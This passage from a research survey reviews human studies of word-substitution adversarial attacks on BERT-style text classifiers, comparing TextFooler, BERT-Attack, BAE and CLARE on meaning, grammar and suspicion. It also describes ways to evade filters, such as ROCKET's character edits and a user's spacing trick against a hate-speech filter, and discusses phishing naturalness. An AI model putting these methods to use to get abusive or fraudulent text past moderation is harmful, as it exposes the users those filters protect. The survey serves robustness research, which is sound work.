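The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset. Raters also found the surviving texts harder to spot. When asked to tell altered one-sentence reviews from genuine ones, they were right 69.2% of the time with TextFooler and 58.8% of the time with the tightened attack. Guessing would give 50%.

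The word-vector threshold limited the attack more than the sentence filter did. Without the threshold, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of the IMDB reviews, slightly more than ordinary TextFooler, even with the sentence filter still at 0.98. Without the sentence filter, it succeeded on 45.0%. The gap was smaller on the one-sentence reviews, where the success rates were 52.9% and 28.7%. In a long review, changing a single word probably affects the sentence vector too little for even a very strict filter to reject the change. This is a problem for BERT-Attack and CLARE, which check sentence similarity but set no minimum similarity between the old word and the new one.

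Chiang and Lee found that many of the tightened attack's changes only altered a word's ending, often ungrammatically. They trace this to two of the filters. In the counter-fitted vectors, other forms of a word tend to lie closer to it than its synonyms do, so a higher threshold favours "recommends" over "commend" as a replacement for "recommend". LanguageTool should then catch the errors, but it misses most wrong verb forms. Chiang and Lee corrupted an average of 4.37 verbs in each of 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool had found no mistakes, and it then detected only 0.97 errors per text. Morris and colleagues report a zero rate of new grammar errors, but this covers only errors that LanguageTool can detect.

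This criticism concerns grammar more than meaning. In one of its successes, the tightened attack changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and the classifier's answer changed from negative to positive. The meaning hardly changed, and nobody would read the new sentence as praise, so it is a better example of a classifier error than the sappy motorbike example.

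Hauser and colleagues raise a different objection, that thresholds set where the average rater agrees also exclude acceptable changes that score lower. If so, the success rates of 5% to 15% understate how often a change that preserves the meaning would fool the classifier.

Morris and colleagues examined two attacks, both of which take their candidates from neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors. Neither attack uses a masked language model, so the ratings can't show whether BERT's suggestions would do better.

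### One replacement at a time

Hauser and colleagues compared four attacks from the TextAttack library on BERT classifiers for AG News and short Yelp reviews. The attacks were TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and PWWS, which dates from 2019 and takes synonyms from WordNet.

For each attack, ten people rated each of 100 pairs of an original word and its replacement, shown without context. Five people rated each of another 100 pairs per attack, shown inside an 11-word fragment with the changed word highlighted. Raters said how far they agreed that "the change preserves the meaning of the text fragment", or the equivalent for isolated words, on a scale from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") through 4 ("Neutral") to 7 ("Strongly Agree"). In the table, a change is acceptable if its average rating was above 5 ("Somewhat Agree").

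| Attack | Words alone, average | Words alone, acceptable | In context, average | In context, acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 22% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 21% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 4% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 0% | 1.85 | 3% |

Every average is below neutral. The order of the attacks is more surprising, because TextFooler did best on meaning but worse than the other two on fluency. In the BAE paper's human study, annotators rated BAE's texts as more natural than TextFooler's. In the CLARE paper's tests, BERT-Attack added about a sixth as many grammar errors per story as TextFooler. But "fitting into the context and preserving semantics is not the same thing", as Hauser and colleagues write, and here raters accepted 24 of TextFooler's 100 changes in context, 7 of BERT-Attack's and 3 of BAE's.

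With only 100 changes per attack, BERT-Attack's measured rate of 7% is consistent with a true rate plausibly anywhere from about 3% to 14%. The difference between BERT-Attack and BAE is therefore uncertain, but the difference between each of them and TextFooler is not.

Context affected the attacks differently. PWWS scored almost as well as TextFooler on isolated words, but its score fell by more than a point once raters could see the sentence. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, which lists them for every sense of a word, and does not check which sense the text uses. "Urge" is a synonym of "recommend" when a travel agent recommends staying at home, but not in "I highly recommend it". In a separate analysis of PWWS on AG News, Chiang and Lee classified 75.4% of its 26,600 replacements as synonyms for the wrong sense of the word and 20.2% as synonyms for the right one.

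The scores for BERT-Attack and BAE rose slightly in context, by 0.28 and 0.21 respectively, as one would expect for words chosen to suit the sentence. The samples of words differed, however, so the gains may be partly chance. An 11-word fragment may also leave out the information that shows why a replacement works. For example, CLARE's change from "the chipmaker" to "Qualcomm" preserves the meaning only for a reader who knows which company the story is about.

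In a trial run by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers then added a note to the word-pair form explaining that fitting the same context was not enough, with "Today was a (good bad) day" as the example. They also included pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch", and rejected workers who gave strange answers to them.

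The note was probably necessary, but it warned raters about the kind of error that masked language models make, so it may have made them stricter with BERT-Attack and BAE. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the low scores also appear in the fragments, where raters could see the change in context.

### Which BAE the raters judged

This study used TextAttack's version of BAE, which replaces words but leaves out the published attack's insertion modes. It rejects a replacement if the surrounding 15 words fall below a USE similarity of 0.936, while the BAE paper's threshold is 0.8. Unlike the BAE paper's own program, it also compares each new text with the original text, so small differences can't add up unnoticed.

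BAE's strict USE filter made the attack much weaker. BAE fooled the classifier on 14.27% of the AG News stories and 31.50% of the Yelp reviews, while BERT-Attack, with a USE threshold of only 0.2, fooled it on 79.43% and 93.47%. Raters still gave BAE's few successes the lowest scores of all, which suggests that USE measures meaning poorly. If it measured meaning well, those successes should have been unusually faithful to the original.

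The library arrived at 0.936 by correcting for the division by π that is missing from the TextFooler code, but it seems to apply the correction inconsistently. If BAE's program has the same error, its threshold of 0.8 allowed an angle of at most 0.2 radians, and the corrected value is

$$1 - \frac{0.2}{\pi} \approx 0.936$$

The value 0.936 is a threshold for similarity based on the angle, and TextAttack's version of TextFooler applies its own corrected threshold to that measure. TextAttack's BAE instead applies 0.936 to the plain cosine, which allows an angle of about 0.36 radians. Limiting the angle to 0.2 radians would require a cosine of at least 0.98. The tested filter was therefore stricter than the one in the paper, but for any single change it may have been looser than the one in the authors' program.

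BAE's replacement words were also strangely rare. On AG News, the median word BAE removed occurred 617 times in the classifier's training data, and the median word it added occurred 4 times. For BERT-Attack, the figures were 585 and 344. Both attacks are supposed to use words to which BERT assigns a high probability, so BAE's replacements should have been fairly common too.

Hauser and colleagues suggest that attacks with stricter filters have to rely on words that the classifier has barely learned. Another possible explanation is a programming error. According to TextAttack's *Releases*, the component that supplies words from a masked language model picked the least probable words first until version 0.2.15 fixed it. The library's later code starts with the most probable words. Hauser and colleagues don't say which version they used, so it is unclear whether the error affected their results.

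Word fragments might also explain some of the rarity. The rating form stated that some of the "words" were only fragments, but Garg and Ramakrishnan had filtered fragments out of BAE's candidates. Either way, BAE's score of 1.85 is weak evidence about the attack they published. BERT-Attack's 2.55 is more reliable evidence of what happens when an attacker replaces words with BERT's suggestions, although that attack also came from the library.

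### From single changes to whole texts

Most attacks change several words, so a text can contain both good and bad replacements. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every change in it is acceptable. If v is the share of single changes that raters accept and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words, they estimate the share of valid attacks as

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\, v^{\,i}$$

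where N is the largest number of changes allowed. For BERT-Attack, v is 0.07. A text with one changed word therefore has a 7% chance of being valid, and a text with two has a chance of 0.07 × 0.07, or 0.49%. With three changes, it is about 0.03%.

The last step is to average over the attacks. As a made-up example, suppose that 20% of the successful attacks change one word, 30% change two and 50% change three. The estimate is then 0.20 × 7% + 0.30 × 0.49% + 0.50 × 0.03%, or about 1.6%, and nearly all of it comes from the attacks that change one word.

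Using the real counts, Hauser and colleagues calculate that the share of successful attacks that preserve meaning is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. They therefore claim that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

TextFooler's lead shrinks in this calculation because TextFooler changes so many words. In the examples Hauser and colleagues generated from the AG News training data, it replaced an average of 24% of the words, or about ten per story. Even if raters accepted 90% of an attack's individual changes, only 35% of texts with ten changes would be valid by this definition.

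The formula assumes that the changes in a text are independent, so one good replacement doesn't affect the chance that the next is good. Hauser and colleagues admit this is false, since each change affects later ones, but they argue that the error makes their estimates too generous. They point out that most of the attacks choose the most similar candidate for the final change, which makes it milder than the earlier ones. Unequal chances do lower the product. If two changes have a 2% and a 12% chance of being acceptable, the average is 7%, but the chance that both are acceptable is 0.24%, compared with 0.49% if each had a 7% chance.

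This argument doesn't work for texts with a single change, where the final change is the only one. These texts contribute most of the estimate, and if final changes are better than average, they should be valid more often than the formula implies. With a 12% chance for single changes, the estimate in the invented example above would be about 2.5% instead of 1.6%.

Hauser and colleagues also argue that people are less likely to say the meaning survived when they see several changes together, even if each change would be acceptable alone. They present this as a strong assumption and did not test it. Small shifts in meaning could well add up, but a reader might also forgive one doubtful adjective in a long review, and their definition does not allow for that.

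Good changes may also cluster in particular texts, which would make the formula too pessimistic. Some texts are probably easier to alter well because their important words have real synonyms. In the extreme case where all acceptable changes fall in the same few texts, a BERT-Attack text with two changes would have a 7% chance of being valid instead of 0.49%.

A text is valid only if every change in it is acceptable, so the share of valid texts can't exceed the share of acceptable changes, provided that this share is about the same in lightly and heavily altered texts. In that case, at most 24% of the texts from TextFooler, 7% from BERT-Attack and 3% from BAE are valid. These limits hold however the changes depend on one another, so most of the attacks fail this test even without the independence assumption behind the figure of 96% to 99%.

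### Requiring the two words to be related

Sentence similarity did not ensure that BAE's replacements kept the meaning of the original words, so Hauser and colleagues added a word-level filter. It required each replacement to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word in the counter-fitted vectors. TextFooler already has this filter, so its results stay the same.

| Attack | AG News, success before | AG News, with the filter | Yelp, success before | Yelp, with the filter |
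|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 84.99% | 84.99% | 90.47% | 90.47% |
| PWWS | 64.95% | 16.38% | 92.23% | 33.26% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.43% | 20.72% | 93.47% | 49.53% |
| BAE | 14.27% | 0.32% | 31.50% | 0.41% |

BERT-Attack's success rate fell by about three quarters on AG News and by nearly half on Yelp. BAE's successes fell to three out of roughly 946 news stories. Each replacement word BAE used had to be among BERT's suggestions, have a vector close to the original word's and pass the strict USE filter, and almost no words meet all three conditions.

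The threshold of 0.5 is low. In these vectors, perfect synonyms should score 1 and perfect antonyms 0. All of TextFooler's replacements pass, including "pompous" for "powerful", yet raters accepted only 24% of them. So most of BERT-Attack's successes on news stories depended on words that, by this measure, were not even loosely related to the originals.

The vectors ignore context, so the filter would probably also reject some good replacements, such as "Qualcomm" for "the chipmaker". But when Hauser and colleagues had people rate changes in context, people accepted them more often as the similarity of the two words rose, so the filter is unlikely to have removed mainly good replacements.

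These results suggest that if an attacker needs to preserve meaning, a masked language model is more useful for choosing among words already known to be related than for finding replacements itself, since it could reject related words that don't fit the sentence. BERT-Attack and BAE use the model to find the replacements, on the theory that context can take the place of a list of related words.

Hauser and colleagues also measured how much TextFooler gains by comparing each new text with the previous version instead of the original:

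| TextFooler's settings | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence filter | 88.79% | 91.40% |
| Standard filter, comparison with the previous version | 84.99% | 90.47% |
| Same threshold, comparison with the original | 24.95% | 49.22% |
| Word similarity 0.7, sentence similarity 0.9 | 11.63% | 25.18% |
| Word similarity 0.8, sentence similarity 0.9 | 7.51% | 11.09% |

The standard filter barely restricted the attack, since removing it raised the success rate by less than four points. Comparing each version with the original at the same threshold cut the success rate on AG News by 60 points. The last two rows also compare each version with the original. With the strictest settings, the success rates are close to those Morris and colleagues got on other datasets with a different sentence encoder and higher thresholds.

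### When only the label has to survive

The BAE paper's annotators still recognised the sentiment of about 85% of BAE-R's texts, and BERT-Attack's judges gave the expected label to 85% of its altered IMDB reviews. Hauser and colleagues' raters accepted 3% of BAE's replacements and 7% of BERT-Attack's as keeping the meaning, though the versions of the attacks differed. These results don't contradict each other, because replacing a word can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label.

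Whether the stricter test is appropriate depends on what the attacker wants. Tonni and colleagues cite an earlier argument that people trying to get past a filter for offensive content need the insult to come through, but that it doesn't matter if the text looks altered or incidental details change. Someone who posts fake reviews mainly needs readers to believe they are genuine and get the intended impression of the product. But a fraudster whose message has to give a particular bank and deadline needs both to stay unchanged.

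The objection is weaker against Hauser and colleagues' main claim, because they were testing what the attacks' designers had claimed. The BERT-Attack paper presents the attack's small number of changes as a sign that the text keeps its meaning, and the BAE paper claims better semantic coherence. The word ratings are strong evidence against both claims.

The ratings are weaker evidence for the title's claim that BERT is robust. If an altered review is still plainly negative and BERT calls it positive, BERT has made a mistake, even if some details of the review changed. Hauser and colleagues did not ask their raters for labels, so we can't tell from the ratings how many of the classifier's errors were real.

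Their word counts suggest that some were not. They checked how many of the removed and inserted words were relatively more frequent in texts of the correct class than in those of any other class. On Yelp, which has two classes, this was true of 75% of the words that BERT-Attack removed but only 36% of those it inserted. The attack tended to replace evidence for the right class with words more typical of the wrong one, and a person might well draw the same conclusion from them as the classifier. The counts are less reliable for BAE, because a word that occurs four times in the training data can easily be more frequent in one class by chance.

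How often a change in meaning changes the correct label also depends on the task. Hauser and colleagues studied only sentiment and topic classification, where a text can lose many details and keep its label. In textual entailment, a single detail often decides the answer, so requiring every changed word to keep its meaning would be much closer to what an attacker needs.

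## How 378 readers judged adversarial texts

Hauser and colleagues asked people whether each replacement kept the meaning, but not what label they would give the altered text. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy asked both questions, along with others about grammar, clarity and suspicion. Their 378 readers judged the output of nine word-level attacks, including BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE. According to the readers, BAE and CLARE introduced grammar errors least often, but were also the worst at keeping the original label and meaning.

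### The questionnaire

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the attacks from the TextAttack library against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on three sentiment datasets: IMDB, Yelp and a set of one-sentence film reviews. The attacks changed the classifier's answer on 25,283 texts. The researchers drew 3,168 of these altered texts, each at most 50 words long. They sorted the texts into bands by the share of words changed (up to 5%, 5% to 10%, and so on up to 40%) and took up to 50 texts per attack from each band.

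Each participant went through three parts:

1. The participant read ten texts one at a time, five altered and five untouched, and never saw two versions of the same text. For each one, they chose a positive or negative label, said whether it respected the rules of grammar, rated how clear it was from 1 to 4, and judged whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Anyone who answered "computer-altered" then picked out the words they suspected.
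2. The participant read four more altered texts, learned how many words had changed in each, and picked that many.
3. The participant saw those four texts again beside their originals, and said whether the changes introduced grammar errors and whether they preserved the meaning, from 1 ("No") through 2 ("Somehow") and 3 ("Almost") to 4 ("Yes").

The figures for labels, suspicion and clarity come from people who read a single text, while those for added errors and meaning come from people who compared two versions.

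| Texts | Given the original label | Thought computer-altered | Clarity (1 to 4) | Grammar errors added | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 29.0% | 1.7 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 55.4% | 2.07 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 16.4% | 1.7 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 50.5% | 2.47 |
| Originals | 88.78% | 21.43% | 3.44 | | |

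TextFooler added errors to half its texts, but readers still gave its texts the original label almost as often as they did for unaltered reviews. A faster version of the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, which like TextFooler chooses among words with similar vectors, kept the label in 84.2% of judgements. Readers' labels for CLARE's texts matched the original only slightly more often than random guessing would, although CLARE added errors to only one text in six. Each attack's label figure is based on about 190 to 230 judgements and could be off by five to seven points, but the 30-point gap between TextFooler and the two fluent attacks is far too large to be due to chance.

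BERT-Attack also takes its words from a masked language model, but its texts were not fluent. Readers found new errors in 55.4% of them, the highest rate of the nine attacks. One likely reason, which the study did not test, is that BERT-Attack's candidates include many other forms of the visible word, and it has no part-of-speech filter to remove them.

### How a fluent antonym produces these scores

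Suppose a review reads "a warm and consistently funny family film", and an attack masks "warm" and "funny" in turn. "Cold" and "dull" fit the gaps well, and both should push a sentiment classifier towards the negative label. A participant who reads only "a cold and consistently dull family film" will find it grammatical and clear, and will label it negative. If the same participant also sees the original, they will say that the changes introduced no errors but did not preserve the meaning.

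A neighbour-based attack might instead produce "a warm and consistently comical families film", which reads badly but is still praise. The participant would give it the original label, report a new grammar error, and perhaps say that it "almost" keeps the meaning. An attack that often makes the first kind of change will have scores like CLARE's, and one that often makes the second kind will have scores like TextFooler's.

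TextAttack's version of BAE lacks the antonym filter used in the published attack. This may explain much of the drop in label agreement from about 85% in the BAE paper to 55.4% here. CLARE also lacks an antonym filter, but its altered news stories had lost little label agreement, probably because an antonym can reverse a review's sentiment but will seldom turn a sports story into a business story.

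A score close to 50% could also mean that readers were guessing because the texts made no sense. A rough calculation helps to separate the two possibilities. Let *a* be the share of untouched texts that people label as expected, *g* the same share for altered texts, and *s* the share of altered texts whose sentiment has really reversed. If the reversed texts are as easy to read as untouched ones,

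$$g = (1-s)\,a + s\,(1-a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{a-g}{2a-1}$$

With *a* = 0.888 and *g* = 0.554, *s* is about 43% for BAE and CLARE. It is 23% for BERT-Attack and 4% for TextFooler. If no texts were reversed and some were instead so unclear that readers guessed, the share of unclear texts for BAE and CLARE would have to be (*a* − *g*) / (*a* − 0.5), or 86%.

The clarity ratings make the second account, confusion, hard to believe for CLARE, whose texts scored 2.88, the second-highest average of the nine attacks. Many of its readers probably understood a review whose meaning had changed. The evidence against confusion is weaker for BAE, whose 2.64 is close to the average for all altered texts. Both attacks likely produced some mixture of reversal and confusion.

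Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people put 28.14% of altered texts in a different class from the original. But people also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11.22% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for the difference, about 17 percentage points.

### When the classifier is right

Every altered text in the study had changed the label DistilBERT chose, and there were only two labels. A reader who rejected the original label therefore chose the same one as DistilBERT. This happened in 44.6% of judgements for BAE and CLARE.

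If such a review now expresses the opposite opinion, the correct label has changed, and a classifier that gives the new label is right. A reader who takes "a cold and consistently dull family film" as a complaint is also right, but may wrongly believe that the reviewer wrote those words. BAE probably produced many texts that readers judged correctly for sentiment but not for origin, since about half its texts passed as human writing.

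An attack's success rate counts every text that changes the classifier's answer, whether or not the edit also changed the opinion the text expresses. If an attack changes the answer on 800 of 1,000 reviews, and 43% of those 800 now express the opposite opinion, the reported success rate is 80%, but the classifier answered 344 of the altered reviews correctly and erred on only 456. The study's percentages can't be used to correct published success rates in this way, because it drew its texts evenly across edit sizes and an attack's normal output is not spread evenly. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) had already warned that changing the correct output along with the classifier's output defeats the purpose of an adversarial example. It found that few of the works it reviewed took this into account.

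The search encourages this problem, because making the old label false reliably lowers a competent classifier's confidence in it. In a small example, *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) took a language model that paraphrases sentences and trained it further to fool a classifier of financial news. The original paraphraser kept the correct label in every case people checked, but it rarely fooled the classifier. After the training, it kept the label in 59% of cases, compared with 50% for the strongest rival attack. According to the paper, such rates vary a great deal with the instructions, the strictness of the raters and the dataset, so these numbers can't be compared directly with the 55.4% for BAE and CLARE, even though they are similar.

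Mislabelled texts also do damage after the attack if a developer adds them to the training data with their original labels, because the classifier then learns that "consistently dull" is praise. Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) report a similar problem in *TaeBench* with attacks on filters for toxic comments. These attacks often produce invalid or ambiguous texts, which are less useful for testing or improving a filter, so the team built a quality check that uses both models and people.

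### Grammar ratings with and without the original

The published grammar results seem to reverse when readers see the original text. When texts are read alone, CLARE has the highest share with grammar errors, at 53.8%, and BERT-Attack the lowest, at 23.7%. When the original is shown alongside, CLARE has the lowest share, at 16.4%, and BERT-Attack the highest, at 55.4%.

Readers who see the original can leave out the reviewer's own mistakes, which could explain why CLARE's figure drops. That doesn't explain why BERT-Attack's figure more than doubles, since the errors an attack adds are also there when the text stands alone. Readers may notice more slips when they compare versions, and participants saw different texts in the two parts, but neither seems enough to explain why the order of the attacks reverses.

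A simpler explanation is that the first set of answers was mislabeled. The questionnaire asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "Yes" meant that the text had no errors. If the researchers counted "Yes" as "errors exist", readers found 53.8% of CLARE's texts grammatical and only 23.7% of BERT-Attack's, and the two parts of the study agree. Consistent with this, attacks with higher error figures in the first part tended to have lower figures for added errors in the second, with a rank correlation of −0.8 across all nine attacks.

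This reading would also explain two other odd results. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that texts with grammar errors aroused less suspicion than texts without them (44.6% against 73.0%), and that people saw fewer errors as the attacks changed more words, while the grammar checker LanguageTool found more. They conclude that perceived grammar is not a relevant sign of naturalness. If the answers were reversed, ungrammatical texts would be more suspicious and people would see more errors as more words changed, as most people would expect. The suspected mistake is an inference from the wording of the form, but it can be checked against the raw answers, which Dyrmishi (2023) has published. It would not affect the figures for added errors, because that question asked about errors directly.

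Readers thought that 40.6% of all the altered texts contained new errors, while LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 17.7%. The automatic counts in the CLARE paper may therefore be too low for all the attacks it compared, though CLARE still does better than TextFooler when people rate the texts.

### Reading a text alone and beside its original

Later work shows that the two kinds of reading can give quite different results on the same texts. Tonni and colleagues had crowd workers read one-sentence film reviews on their own and rate them from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). TextFooler's versions averaged 2.24, close to the originals' 2.05.

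In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, the same three researchers (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) then showed readers those TextFooler texts beside their originals, with the changed words in colour. Readers rated how close the two versions were, from 1 ("very close") to 5 ("very different"). The average was 2.94, and only 17% of the pairs scored 1. The researchers also tested customer reviews from Trustpilot, where about 10% of the pairs scored 1. The two scales measure different things, so 2.24 and 2.94 can't be compared directly. Still, a reader without the original would have had little reason to object to many of these texts.

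Some of the changes looked absurd next to the original. In a review about importing cables "from the us and china", TextFooler replaced "china" with "porcelain". Changing names like this made people rate the two versions as further apart, at 3.12 on average compared with 2.82 for all the Trustpilot pairs.

People did not agree more when they could see what had changed. Tonni and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance of three raters' answers from the middle one, which can range from 0 to 1.33. For film reviews, it was 0.61 whether or not raters could see the changes.

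A person who receives a message normally sees only the altered version, so the questions about texts read alone are the right ones for predicting their reaction. The comparison with the original matters to the sender, who needs to know whether the altered text still says what they meant.

### Clarity and suspicion

Readers suspected texts from all nine attacks far more often than genuine reviews. The rates were 46.5% to 68.5% for the attacks and 21.43% for the originals. BAE's texts drew less suspicion than TextFooler's by 11 points and CLARE's by about 6, and the smaller difference could well be chance.

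Participants were much more likely to suspect altered texts that they found unclear. They thought a computer had altered 86.8% of the altered texts they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". The second figure is only slightly above the rate for unaltered reviews. Participants answered the question about clarity just before the one about alteration, so their first answer may have influenced their second. But the result fits cases where an attack replaces a word with an antonym that reads fluently, because the sentence stays clear and readers have no reason to suspect it.

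Participants found it easier to notice that a text had been altered than to find the changed words. They identified 45.28% of the changed words in the texts they had already called computer-altered, and 52.38% in the second part, where they knew how many to look for. In that part, the words changed by the three attacks that use masked language models were the hardest to find, at 39.4% for CLARE, 44.3% for BERT-Attack and 45.3% for BAE. Random choices would have found roughly a fifth to a quarter of the changed words, because the attacks had changed about that share of the text. Using a language model does seem to help hide the changed words, which blend into the sentence even when the sentence as a whole looks odd.

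Whether it also makes readers less suspicious is much less certain, because Tonni and colleagues found the opposite order. BAE's texts had the highest average suspicion score of the four attacks they tested, at 2.68, higher even than the 2.55 for an attack that inserts typing errors. Raters scored 35% of BAE's texts 4 or 5, compared with 21% of TextFooler's. The researchers say they don't know why their ranking differs from the earlier one. Sampling may be one reason, because Dyrmishi and colleagues selected texts by edit size, which ensured that their survey included heavily altered texts, while Tonni and colleagues did not. The order stayed the same when Tonni and colleagues told a new group of raters to expect more altered sentences than real ones, although suspicion of the originals also rose, from 2.05 to 2.42.

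The form of the question also affects how suspicious readers appear to be. If only scores of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, the raters suspected 27% of the altered texts and 17% of the originals. If every score above 1 counts, the figures are 71% and 61%. Dyrmishi and colleagues, who allowed only two answers, found a figure of 60.33% for altered texts. Their format doesn't distinguish the many people who leaned one way without much confidence from those who were sure.

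### Short English reviews, sampled by edit size

Because of the sampling, 76 of the 194 judgements on BERT-Attack's texts in the first part concerned texts in which the attack had changed between 35% and 40% of the words, far more than its average in the BERT-Attack paper. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that larger edits made texts less clear, more suspicious and less faithful to the original, so people would probably have rated a random sample of the attacks' output more favourably. Edit size had no measurable effect on labels, however, which makes sense if one antonym is enough to reverse a short review. The low label scores of BAE and CLARE are therefore unlikely to come from the sampling alone.

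The results may not hold for longer texts. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested attacks on language models that review academic papers, and asked people with experience of academic writing to find the altered papers. These readers knew that some papers had been attacked, but they identified the ones altered by BERT-Attack with 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, and found the altered places 8% of the time. The paper attributes this to replacements that preserve the meaning. Length may explain just as much, since readers can miss a few bad words in a long article whatever those words mean, so their failure to notice a change isn't evidence that it was harmless.

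The study covers only sentiment. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) applied the study's test of validity to reading comprehension. Two annotators, with a third to settle disagreements, judged 210 passages in which naturally occurring edits had turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one. They decided that a person could still find the right answer in 86% of the passages. No attack had selected the edits for their effect on a model, which may be why so many of the passages were still answerable.

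All the texts were in English. Readers' fluency made little difference to their labels, which agreed with the original in 72.4% of judgements by people with limited proficiency and 70.7% of those by native speakers. But native speakers reported more new errors, 45.0% compared with 31.7% for people with limited proficiency. *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2024) used a much smaller panel of four native speakers, who rated 150 altered Arabic reviews for grammar and meaning.

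### Attackers who don't mind being noticed

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that fake news, hate speech, spam and phishing are all meant for human readers, so an altered text is a relevant threat only if it is both valid and natural. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) had rejected the requirement that the text be natural. They argued that a real attacker wants to get past a filter and convey a harmful message, and that it doesn't matter how visible the changes are.

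Their example is an offensive post. PWWS, the attack based on WordNet, turned "place" into "topographic" and "toaster" into "wassailer", so the post no longer made sense. A real user put a space inside the swear word and added "peace peace peace" at the end. This second version was obviously written to dodge a filter, but the abuse is still readable. To study such evasion, researchers can use the more than 600,000 altered spellings that Le, Lee and colleagues gathered from human-written texts in *Perturbations in the Wild*, or the test set *NoisyHate* (2023), which consists of altered words from real online posts.

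Chen and colleagues also object to attacks like BERT-Attack because real filters usually accept or reject a post without revealing a confidence score, sending hundreds of queries for one message is impractical, and most people who want to evade a filter have never used a language model to do it. They wrote a simple program, ROCKET, that needs only the filter's decision. It adds spaces and stray characters, deletes, swaps or substitutes letters, and attaches distracting words. The table gives success rates from 2022, with the average number of queries in brackets.

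| Filter | BERT-Attack | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 56.8% (139) | 72.4% (19) |
| Sensitive information in emails | 90.3% (141) | 84.5% (21) |
| Unverified product reviews | 43.0% (1,625) | 38.7% (219) |
| Unreliable news | 7.0% (3,967) | 7.2% (300) |
| Spam | 2.2% (4,336) | 1.1% (60) |

ROCKET succeeds more often on only two of the five tasks, and on news the difference is negligible. Its main advantage is that it gets similar results with between a seventh and a seventieth of the queries. Neither program is very effective against the spam filter.

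Chen and colleagues put fooling the filter, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries first among an attacker's priorities, ahead of small edits, low perplexity and good grammar. They and Dyrmishi's team agree that the text must keep its meaning, and disagree only about whether it must look natural. BAE and CLARE do badly by both standards because they are weak at preserving meaning. Their clearest strength is grammar, which Chen and colleagues consider secondary.

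Each side of the disagreement about naturalness is right about different attackers. Someone who posts abuse loses nothing if the target notices the odd spelling. But a phishing message works only if the recipient trusts it, and Tonni and colleagues point out that standard security advice is to look for errors and poor writing. They also argue that naturalness matters for fake reviews, and Chen and colleagues concede that it matters for spam and fake news. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) had linguists choose which of two altered texts better preserved the meaning and, separately, which sounded more authentic. The form they filled in explicitly linked authenticity to trust, describing an inauthentic text as one whose information "you wouldn't trust".

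Whether readers accept the altered text also matters for some harmless uses. In the Trustpilot experiment, the classifier predicted whether a man or a woman had written the review. A customer who wants to hide their gender needs a review that sounds normal and makes the same complaint, so "porcelain" doesn't help them just because it preserves the sentiment. A researcher who only wants to count a classifier's mistakes can tolerate clumsy sentences, but has to know that the original label is still correct.

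Chen and colleagues released their five tasks as a benchmark, Advbench, and later researchers have adopted the tasks more readily than the priorities. *Q-FAKER* (2025) tests its attack on four of them, including spam and disinformation, and measures text quality by USE similarity, perplexity and added grammar errors. A spam email could do well on all three measures even if the attack had changed the product being advertised.

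## Substitutions written by people and a benchmark filtered by people

In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers often thought that BAE and CLARE had reversed a review's sentiment. The masked language model may be at fault, since it can suggest "bad" as a replacement for "good". But it may also be that nobody can reliably change a good classifier's answer by swapping single words without changing what the text says. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) gave the task to people, who understand the difference between such words, in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*.

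### Forty-three people attack a classifier

Mozes and colleagues recruited 43 workers on Mechanical Turk to fool a RoBERTa classifier trained on IMDB film reviews. The classifier labelled 93.8% of the test reviews correctly. In three practice tasks, the workers wrote reviews with a given sentiment, wrote reviews meant to fool the classifier, and changed words in existing reviews without restrictions. In the main task, each worker received four reviews and had to fool the classifier while preserving meaning and grammar. They could replace single words but not insert or delete any.

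The web page coloured each word by how much the classifier's confidence changed when an unknown token replaced it, which gave the workers a word-importance ranking to guide them. After each round of changes, the page showed how the classifier responded. Workers had to submit at least 15 rounds before moving on to the next review.

The instruction to preserve meaning and grammar made the task much harder. Workers fooled the classifier on 86% of reviews in the unrestricted practice task, but on only 49% of the 170 usable reviews in the main task. Academic researchers with experience in language processing succeeded even less often in the main task.

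Mozes and colleagues then ran four attacks from the TextAttack library on the same 170 reviews: TextFooler, BAE-R, a faster version of the genetic attack, and SememePSO. SememePSO finds replacement words in HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into basic units, and tests many combinations of those words. Other people rated the sentiment of each text from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and a separate group rated its naturalness from 1 to 5.

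| Source of the changes | Success rate | Sentiment kept | Fall in naturalness | Words changed | Queries | Reviews with added grammar errors |
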